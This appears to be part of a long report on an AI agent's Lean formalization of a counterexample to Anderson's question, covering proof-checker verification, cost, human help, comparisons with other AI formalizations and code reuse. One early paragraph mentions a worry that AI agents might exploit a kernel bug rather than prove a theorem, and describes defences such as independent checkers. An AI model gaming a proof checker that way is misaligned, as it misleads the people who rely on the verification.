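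*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the code consists of 175,187 modules and that the exported proof is about 62 gigabytes. The main theorems use only the three standard axioms. nanoda, a proof checker written in Rust, accepted the export after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64 threads.

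Some proof checkers failed at first without finding an error, so a reviewer has to distinguish a checker that could not complete the check from one that rejected the proof. An older version of con-leche could not check the proof because it did not support one of the types in it, and a newer version accepted it. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its default step limit on five modules, which passed once Sutherland raised the limit.

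The communities used several checkers because the kernel itself can have bugs, and independently written programs are unlikely to share the same one. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026, and that a short spike of discoveries followed in Lean's kernel and other checkers. In response, Breitner created con-leche, a checker with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it cannot accept a proof of a false statement. Some people worried that AI agents might exploit a kernel bug instead of proving a theorem, but Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked.

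Ju and colleagues report checking the Anderson project with Comparator, but they don't report a run with a second kernel. An earlier edition of The Lean Language Reference describes Comparator as using only Lean's official kernel, while the tool's current documentation lists nanoda as an optional second kernel. Anyone can now repeat the Anderson check with `enable_nanoda` set to `true`. Archon's proof probably doesn't depend on a kernel bug, but a second checker would reduce that risk further with little extra effort.

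## Time, cost and the effect of human help

Archon's formalization cost about $100 in subscription fees, or about $2,000 at pay-per-use prices. Ju and colleagues report about 80 hours of agent runtime within a one-week project. Archon ran on three Claude Code Max subscriptions at $200 a month each and used roughly 70% of each account's weekly quota.

### Two prices for the same run

A subscription of $200 a month comes to about $46 a week. This gives several possible prices for the run:

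| What one counts | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The share of the quotas that Archon used | 3 × 70% × $46 | about $97 |
| One week of three subscriptions | 3 × $46 | about $138 |
| Three subscriptions bought only for this run | 3 × $200 | $600 |
| 80 hours at pay-per-use rates | 80 × $24 to $25 | $1,920 to $2,000 |

The three accounts together used 2.1 weekly quotas, so a single subscription could have covered the run in a little over two weeks, for one monthly payment of $200.

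The pay-per-use estimate comes from Archon's two earlier runs on FirstProof problems, for which the team paid for model calls through an API. Problem 4 took about 50 hours and $1,200 ($24 an hour), and Problem 6 took 30 hours and $750 ($25 an hour).

The API price is about twenty times the prorated subscription price, mainly because API customers pay for every token (a word fragment that the model reads or writes), while subscribers pay a flat fee for usage up to a limit. An agent uses tokens quickly because the model must reread much of the context at each step. Many subscribers probably stay far below their limit, so Anthropic can charge much less for a full quota than the same usage would cost through the API. The Anderson run used most of its quotas, so its price per token was unusually low.

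The $2,000 figure also assumes that the Anderson run used as many tokens per hour as the FirstProof runs. The two FirstProof rates are similar, but both come from an earlier version of Archon. The team later shortened the rounds and added the Review Agent, and the hourly cost also depends on how many agents work in parallel. The true cost could easily be half or twice as much.

None of these prices includes Rethlas's 45 minutes, the salaries of the people who built and supervised the system, or any calls to Gemini.

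### Testing the claim of several person-months

Ju and colleagues say the code is comparable to "several person-months of expert effort". They estimated from interviews with Mathlib contributors that an experienced person writes roughly 150 to 250 lines of Lean a day. At that pace, the 19,448 lines would take 78 to 130 working days, or about four to six months, which supports their claim. Archon averaged about 243 lines an hour, close to the most an experienced person would write in a day by that estimate.

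The estimate's main weakness is that it measures work in lines of code. Archon's proofs are verbose, and a single proof often runs to hundreds of lines where an experienced author would use a shorter command. If an expert could have proved the same results in half as many lines, the estimate would fall to 39 to 65 days, or two to three months. But shorter code can take longer to write per line, so the reduction might be smaller. Padding also raises the estimate, so longer proofs of the same results would make Archon appear to have saved more labor.

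The same rule gives an implausible estimate for a much larger project. Anthropic has released a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with 13 million lines. At 150 to 250 lines a day and 250 working days a year, one expert would need between 200 and 350 years to write it. The proof is more than five times as long as Mathlib, so the rule also implies more than five times the labor that over 770 contributors have put into Mathlib. Mathematicians did expect the formalization to take years, but they expected a team to do it with far less code.

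The estimate of two to six person-months could also be too low, because a daily rate for experienced contributors may assume that they already understand the mathematics. For Anderson's question, a Lean expert would first have had to combine the papers by Heitmann, Loepp and Jensen into one construction. The range is reasonable, but Ju and colleagues did not have anyone formalize even part of the argument by hand for comparison.

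### What people did

People contributed to the project in several ways:

- They chose the question and gave it to Rethlas.
- They downloaded the paywalled papers.
- They wrote Archon's instructions.
- They reviewed the specification.

Ju and colleagues describe this human part differently in different places:

| Part of the paper | Wording |
|---|---|
| Abstract | "essentially no human involvement", and later "minimal human involvement" |
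| Introduction | "essentially no human intervention" |
| Description of Archon | "human experts prepare paper references (with agent assistance)" |
| Results of the formalization | "fully autonomous", apart from downloading PDFs |
| Conclusion | a minimal role, "primarily verifying the semantic correctness of statements" |

These descriptions are mostly consistent if each applies to a different stage. "Fully autonomous" describes the period when Archon was writing and repairing proofs. Preparing references was part of the setup, and reviewing the specification was part of the final check. The statement that the operator needed "no mathematical judgment" also applies only to the run, because someone has to understand the definitions to decide whether the specification is right.

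The two descriptions of the preparation, one of experts preparing references and the other of an operator downloading files, are harder to reconcile. The first describes how Archon projects generally start, while the second describes the Anderson run. Archon itself converted and organized the PDFs in that run, so the human part of the preparation was probably small.

The appendices of the May revision describe human help more concretely than the abstract does. They include the specification that a person reviewed, a proof plan that a person wrote for a side experiment, and the only mathematical hint that changed Archon's approach in any of the team's projects. None of this went into the proofs for Anderson's question. Some press coverage left out the qualifications, and Peking University reprinted an article whose headline says that the AI solved the problem "without human input".

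### One run with a written plan and one without

Ju and colleagues also tested whether mathematical guidance would make Archon faster. Late in the project, three proof obligations remained open, all in the proof that Heitmann's intersection of two rings is a UFD. The team saved the project's state and continued from it in two branches.

In one branch, a supervisor gave Archon a detailed proof plan as a Markdown file and told it to use the plan as a reference. The plan had seven steps, a supporting lemma and suggested Lean definitions, and it followed the published route through Krull domains. In the other branch, Archon continued alone.

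| | With the plan | Without the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1 | 2 |
| Time to prove all three obligations | 2 h 12 min | 3 h 43 min |

The branch without the plan took 91 minutes longer than the branch with it, or about 70% more time.

Archon had already begun a proof with Kaplansky's criterion, and in both branches it continued with that proof rather than switch to the route that the plan recommended. It took from the plan only intermediate observations and lemmas that were useful for either route. Ju and colleagues conclude that the help supplied useful facts but did not change Archon's strategy.

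The experiment's one success shows that Archon could finish these obligations without the plan. Archon also used parts of a document without following its overall strategy, which was fortunate because the suggested definition of a Krull domain was wrong.

The experiment cannot establish how much time such a plan usually saves. Language models' output is partly random, so two runs from the same saved state can differ even if both receive the same files. If the durations of identical runs had a standard deviation of one hour, two such runs would differ by 91 minutes or more about 28% of the time. Nobody knows the real variation, because the team ran each branch only once. Repeating both branches five or ten times would have given a much better estimate for a small fraction of the project's cost.

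The session count may also exaggerate the difference. A branch that narrowly fails to finish in one session has to start another, in which the agents reread the status files and make a new plan, so a small difference in progress can add disproportionately to the time.

The measured times don't include the time the supervisor spent writing the plan. If that took longer than the 91 minutes the plan saved Archon, the plan increased the total time spent by person and machine. At the API rate of about $25 an hour, those 91 minutes cost around $38, which would pay for very little of a mathematician's time. Such a plan makes more sense when somebody needs the result quickly or when Archon might otherwise fail.

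The result is also limited because the experiment started late, after Archon had already chosen a workable route. The saving was about 2% of the 80 hours. Help might have saved much more time earlier, when Archon was trying to build the ring $A$ with Zorn's lemma. A short warning that the papers use transfinite recursion for a reason could have prevented a refactoring that took several sessions, but the experiment did not test that.

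Ju and colleagues also write that guidance can lead to "cleaner proof structures", but they do not compare the code from the two branches. Similarly, frenzymath tells users that guiding Archon with their expertise will speed it up. The experiment is consistent with this, but it is the only timed comparison, and the size of the effect is unknown.

### FirstProof and the Vieta hint

In the team's earlier work on FirstProof, one sentence from a person had a clearer effect than the seven-step plan. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, eleven mathematicians released the FirstProof problems in February 2026, each a lemma from their current research. Experts judged the solutions from OpenAI's internal model to be correct for about five of the problems.

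Ju and colleagues chose Problems 4 and 6 because Mathlib supported the necessary background and they considered the problems mathematically significant. Google's research agent Aletheia had failed on both, and OpenAI had solved both with human supervision. Archon only had to formalize OpenAI's proofs.

Because of this selection, the two runs are a poor guide to the average cost of formalizing a FirstProof problem. A problem that needed theory missing from Mathlib would probably have cost more, and one without a correct informal proof might have been impossible to formalize. The results show that Archon could complete research-level proofs before the team added the improvements for Anderson's question.

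Archon formalized Problem 6 without help. Problem 4 contained a step about the location of a polynomial's roots, and Archon tried to prove it with Rouché's theorem or a similar result from complex analysis. Rouché's theorem counts the roots inside a closed curve by comparing the polynomial on that curve with a simpler function. Mathlib lacked the necessary theory, and Archon made no progress for a sustained period. A supervisor then wrote "Use Vieta's formulas." Archon switched to algebra and completed the step within an hour.

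Vieta's formulas express the coefficients of a polynomial through its roots. If a cubic polynomial has roots $r$, $s$ and $t$, then

$$(X-r)(X-s)(X-t) = X^3 - (r+s+t)X^2 + (rs+rt+st)X - rst .$$

Such identities can locate roots without any complex analysis. For example, the roots of $X^3 - 7X + 6$ have sum 0, and the sum of their pairwise products is −7. Therefore

$$r^2+s^2+t^2 = (r+s+t)^2 - 2(rs+rt+st) = 14 .$$

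If the roots are real, each lies between $-\sqrt{14}$ and $\sqrt{14}$, or about −3.74 and 3.74. The actual roots are 1, 2 and −3. Lean can check this calculation with basic algebra.

The supervisor's hint pointed Archon to a route that it had missed and that Mathlib already supported. In the Anderson experiment, the agent already had a better route than the one in the longer plan, which Mathlib did not support. Whether a hint is useful therefore depends more on knowing why the agent is stuck than on how much mathematics the hint contains. However, the Vieta case had no second branch for comparison, so Archon might have found the algebraic argument later on its own, as it did elsewhere in Problem 4 when it replaced the residue theorem.

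In a later project, described in frenzymath's *Archon-FirstProof-problem6-augmentation*, Archon formalized two new proofs by Ingo Althöfer that improve a lower bound in Problem 6 from $\varepsilon/256$ to $\varepsilon/20$ and to $3\varepsilon/40$. The two formalizations together cost around $50, compared with $750 for the original. Much of the saving probably came from extending an existing project.

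### Sphere packing and Fermat's Last Theorem

The Anderson project was small compared with other formalizations by AI in 2026:

| Project | Lean code | Reported time | Human part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson's question, by Archon | 19,448 lines | About 80 hours within a week | Supplying papers, reviewing the specification |
| Sphere packing in dimensions 8 and 24, by Gauss | About 200,000 lines | – | For dimension 8, a blueprint and an existing code repository |
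| Fermat's Last Theorem, by Claude | 13 million lines | 11 days | Occasional high-level instructions |

The company Math, Inc. built Gauss and used it to formalize proofs about how densely equal balls can fill space in 8 and 24 dimensions. Ju and colleagues report that Gauss started the 8-dimensional case from material that people had prepared, but they give no running time. The 24-dimensional case is closer to Archon's task, since Gauss worked directly from the original paper. However, mathematicians had written the sphere packing proofs, while an AI agent had written the informal proof for Anderson's question.

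Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents formalized a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and produced about six billion output tokens. They averaged roughly 49,000 lines an hour, about 200 times Archon's pace. The Fermat system also had more agents and a much newer model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, so the difference in pace doesn't measure how much better the system was organized.

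The human instructions in the Fermat project concerned the order of work more than the content of proofs. For example, Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who led the project, told the agents that one construction "sounds high priority". Archon had no comparable instructions during the Anderson run, but its goal was much smaller and it had a detailed proof to follow.

The software people built also affected the Fermat project. The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively, much as Archon's agents had repeated old mistakes before the team added shared records. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and collaborators at Columbia University had designed. Prove2Me keeps a graph of theorem statements that agents use to choose their next task. It also stores statements separately from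 proofs, which speeds up compilation, and describes each theorem in ordinary language so that other agents can find and reuse it.

The Fermat and Anderson projects used very little human guidance, but some formalizations have used far more. Ju and colleagues mention a result in mathematical physics for which one mathematician guided an AI system interactively over ten days, and a proof of the Brascamp–Lieb theorem on which two experts worked with an agent. Running time alone is therefore a poor measure of how much human labor a project saved.

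Line counts have also grown quickly since the Anderson project. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* lists about 230,000 lines for OpenAI's proof on the forced Navier–Stokes equations and about 600,000 for the later proof without a force. The code for the Riemann hypothesis is far longer.

The closest comparison in price is a small Anthropic experiment that formalized Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The agents finished in three days on three personal Claude Max plans, as many subscriptions as Archon used. If these plans also cost $200 a month each, using all three for three days cost about $59.

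## Whether the code can be read and reused

Archon's code answers Anderson's question, but it is hard to read. Its proofs are long, and Ju and colleagues report that many lemmas and names also fall short of Mathlib's standards. These faults don't affect the theorem, but they make the code harder to learn from, maintain or build on.

### Long proofs and narrow lemmas

Much of the code's length comes from `have` statements, each of which records an intermediate fact and its proof. Archon uses them to follow an argument step by step, as in a written proof, and seldom uses the tactics that let experienced authors combine several steps. When a proof becomes too complex, Archon turns one of its subgoals into a separate lemma, which it simplifies slightly but doesn't generalize.

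The following example is invented, but it has the faults that Ju and colleagues describe. It proves a step from the argument that uses Kaplansky's criterion: if a prime factor $p$ of $y$ does not divide $q$, and $y^n a = qr$, then $p$ divides $r$.

```lean
theorem aux_p_dvd_r (S : Subring T) (p q r a y : S)
    (n : ℕ) (hn : n ≠ 0) (hp : Prime p) (hpy : p ∣ y)
    (hq : ¬ p ∣ q) (h : y ^ n * a = q * r) :
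    p ∣ r := by
  have h1 : y ∣ y ^ n := dvd_pow_self y hn
  have h2 : p ∣ y ^ n := dvd_trans hpy h1
  have h3 : p ∣ y ^ n * a := dvd_mul_of_dvd_left h2 a
  have h4 : p ∣ q * r := by
    rw [← h]
    exact h3
  have h5 : p ∣ q ∨ p ∣ r := hp.dvd_or_dvd h4
  cases h5 with
  | inl h6 => exact absurd h6 hq
  | inr h6 => exact h6
```

The lemma applies only to subrings of $T$, and only when the product $qr$ has the form $y^n a$. The argument needs neither restriction. A version in Mathlib's style could read:

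```lean
theorem Prime.dvd_of_dvd_mul_left {M : Type*}
    [CommMonoidWithZero M] {p q r : M} (hp : Prime p)
    (h : p ∣ q * r) (hq : ¬ p ∣ q) : p ∣ r :=
  (hp.dvd_or_dvd h).resolve_left hq
```

This version works in any structure with a commutative multiplication and a zero, including every commutative ring. It is 4 lines long instead of 14, but the proof that uses it must now show that $p$ divides $qr$. A Mathlib reviewer might even ask the author to drop the lemma, because its proof is short enough to write out wherever it is needed.

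The new name also follows Mathlib's *dot notation*. It begins with `Prime`, so someone with a proof `hp` that $p$ is prime can write `hp.dvd_of_dvd_mul_left`, and Lean finds the theorem. Archon follows this convention only sometimes. `IsQuasiComplete.isWeaklyQuasiComplete` fits it, but `jensen_T_depth_ge_two` starts with the name of Jensen, whose paper needs the bound, and `dim1_wqc_iff_analyticallyIrreducible` contains the abbreviation `wqc`, which only someone who knows the project will understand.

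### What the style affects

The kernel checks a long proof as strictly as a short one, so both versions of the lemma are equally certain. The style matters more when someone updates the project. Archon's code will keep compiling with the versions of Lean and Mathlib it was written for, but newer versions rename theorems and change definitions. When such a change breaks a step that the project repeats, someone has to repair every copy.

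Chains of `have` statements also make the proofs easier to repair, because when an update breaks one, the error message points to a small step with a clear goal. A mathematician who knows little Lean can follow the intermediate facts more easily than a single line that calls a powerful tactic. The narrow lemmas are a bigger obstacle to reuse, because anyone who wants to apply a lemma about $T$ to another ring must first rewrite it.

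The much larger proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is similarly narrow. According to Anthropic (2026), it proves deep results such as Mazur's theorem and Ribet's theorem only in the special cases the argument needs. About 2.5 million of its 13 million lines are generated boilerplate. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the code is more than five times as long as Mathlib but takes nearly twenty times as long to compile, so each line takes up to four times as long to compile on average.

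### Parts that other people could use

The code for N-subrings probably has the clearest potential users. Dugan and Loepp used N-subrings in 2025 to construct other unusual rings, and anyone formalizing that paper could start from Archon's proofs about adjoining elements and taking unions. Some of this code may already be fairly general, since the human-written plan for the side experiment states the intersection lemma for any complete Noetherian local domain, not only for $T$. But Dugan and Loepp also allow rings with zero divisors, so formalizing their paper would require a broader definition.

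Archon's treatment of generic formal fibers would need more redesign. It defines only the property of having a trivial fiber, `HasTrivialGenericFormalFiber`, which is all the counterexample requires. Most research concerns rings whose fibers are not trivial, so a library should define the fiber itself and then state Archon's property in terms of it.

The results of widest interest would be the facts about completions, such as Heitmann's criterion for recognizing a completion and the theorem that completing a quotient gives the same ring as taking the quotient of the completion. Before contributing them to Mathlib, someone would have to check which ones it already has and restate the others using its definitions. The two quasi-completeness properties are more specialized, and Mathlib's maintainers might not want them.

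Nobody appears to have contributed any part of the Anderson project to Mathlib or built another project on it. But Archon did reuse its own code when it extended its formalization of FirstProof's Problem 6 to two sharper bounds. The Next Web reports that the Fermat agents also reused code from their failed first runs, which made up about 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting boilerplate. Agents can evidently build on code that would not meet Mathlib's standards.

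### Getting the code into Mathlib

Mathlib accepts a contribution only after it passes automated tests and a maintainer approves it, according to the Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib*. Archon's project contains no `sorry`, so it meets one basic requirement. Ju and colleagues expect that making the code follow Mathlib's conventions would take "non-trivial human effort".

The work would also have to reach reviewers in small pieces. The roughly 15,000 lines on Jensen's construction would make 75 submissions of 200 lines each, though rewriting would probably shorten the code first. Kevin Buzzard, a Mathlib maintainer at Imperial College London, said in The Next Web in September 2026 that Mathlib had about 3,000 open submissions, with more than 600 active in the review queue. He said that Mathlib did not accept reviews by AI, and that human reviewers were reluctant to read AI-written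 code because most such submissions were poor.

Reviewers also want to know whether AI helped write the code. In a September 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, one participant said that knowing this changes what reviewers look for and what feedback is useful to the author. Niels Voss replied that Mathlib should not put submissions at a disadvantage merely for using AI, since authors might then hide it.

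Code written by people also needs this extra work. *Formalization of the Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture of Marton* (Aaron Anderson, Bakšys and Bayer, 2023) describes a project led by Terence Tao. The team finished the first two phases of the formalization before it began to stabilize the results and contribute them to Mathlib.

### Lean Pool and Tau Ceti

Lean Pool collects completed formalizations that fall outside Mathlib's scope. Vasily Ilin, who guided the ten-day AI formalization in mathematical physics mentioned earlier, created it with Justin Asher at a 2026 hackathon. According to the README of its *lean-pool* repository, Lean Pool replaces Mathlib's demanding human review with automatic checks and a language model's judgment so that the collection can grow faster. In July 2026 it held 129 projects totaling 900,009 lines.

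To be included in Lean Pool, a project must compile without warnings on the latest version of Mathlib, pass Mathlib's style checks and use only the three standard axioms. A language model then judges whether it is significant enough and fits the collection. Archon's project seems a natural candidate, although it is almost three times as long as the average project there. It would need an update and perhaps many small style repairs, but nobody would have to generalize its lemmas, because most projects in Lean Pool are independent of each other.

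Tau Ceti is a single library for which AI agents write the code and review each other's submissions. People direct the work by writing and reviewing *roadmaps*, which set out what the library should contain. The Mathlib Initiative and the organization that develops Lean are incubating it with academic and industry groups. The founders want a significant share of AI formalization to take place in an open library that anyone can build on. They quote the mathematician Bill Thurston's statement that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding," and they leave the work of making mathematics clear to people and libraries like Mathlib.

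The reviewing agents follow written criteria, including generality, naming, reuse and proof quality, that cover the faults in Archon's code. They also look for definitions that don't match the intended mathematics and for theorems that hold only because their hypotheses are never satisfied. A submission may add at most 3,000 lines, so the `Jensen` directory would need at least five submissions, each of which would have to wait for the ones it depends on. Tau Ceti does not submit its code to Mathlib, but Mathlib's contributors are free to adapt it.

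The Anderson project could be divided according to Tau Ceti's rules. The library is meant for foundational material, roughly what a graduate student at a specialist conference would know, and under its rules authors should publish recent research results as separate projects that build on it. The facts about completions could go into Tau Ceti and the counterexample into Lean Pool. N-subrings are a borderline case because they are a standard tool, but only for a small group of specialists.

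In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, thequantummilkman supports a proposed collection that would start with very low expectations for quality, maintenance and longevity. The post also argues for allowing files with `sorry`, which Lean Pool would reject, so that agents could find known theorems there that still need proofs.

### Leaving the code as a certificate

Another option is to leave the code as it is and treat it as a certificate that people run but do not read. A reviewer needs to read only the 30-line specification, and a mathematician who wants to understand the argument can read the paper by Jiang and colleagues. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, observes that people no longer need to write Lean, just as they no longer need to write Python. Some benchmarks already treat formal proofs this way. For example, Lean's leaderboard for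 AI formalization is explicitly not meant to measure whether code is readable or reusable.

Better models strengthen this case. If a later agent can rewrite the whole project for a few dollars, it makes little sense to spend weeks of an expert's time on it now. frenzymath already offers an optional helper for Archon that advises on Mathlib's design, and agents could use its advice to improve old code as well as new.

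A certificate is more useful when it removes more doubt. Buzzard wrote in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* that "Everyone knows the proof is fine", so a certificate for Fermat's Last Theorem removes very little. Buzzard's project has other aims, such as adding basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and creating a document in which people can explore the proof. The certificate for Anderson's question is more useful because the proof was new and few people had read it.

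But a certificate that nobody reuses does not reduce the work of the next formalization. Buzzard, commenting on the Fermat proof, called AI formalizations "robust enough to be built upon" (quoted in a forum thread started by jlebar, 2026). So the main obstacle to reusing Archon's code is probably its narrow lemmas, more than its long proofs.

### Simplifying the mathematics first

Mathematicians have put more effort into simplifying the arguments that AI finds than into tidying its code. On November 5, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) reported on a race to simplify OpenAI's proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. If they existed, these hypothetical zeros of certain functions in number theory would mean that prime numbers behave very strangely. Mathematicians posted a series of simpler versions within weeks of the proof's release.

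Ben Green of the University of Oxford found one of them in conversation with OpenAI's model Astra, and Tao called it "particularly elegant". Others simplified it further with AI. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at the University of Cambridge, was looking for more elementary methods and, as a result, shortened the proof to three pages.

Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who wrote another version, told Quanta Magazine, "I generally won't read AI papers directly." Kerr asks a model for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details and returns with questions when stuck. Someone could study Archon's project the same way, asking an agent to explain the code and using Lean to confirm each step.

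These mathematicians were working on written proofs, but a simpler argument usually shortens the code too. Formalizing Nagata's ring, for example, would avoid Jensen's construction, but it would also leave out N-subrings, the part of Archon's project that specialists are most likely to reuse.
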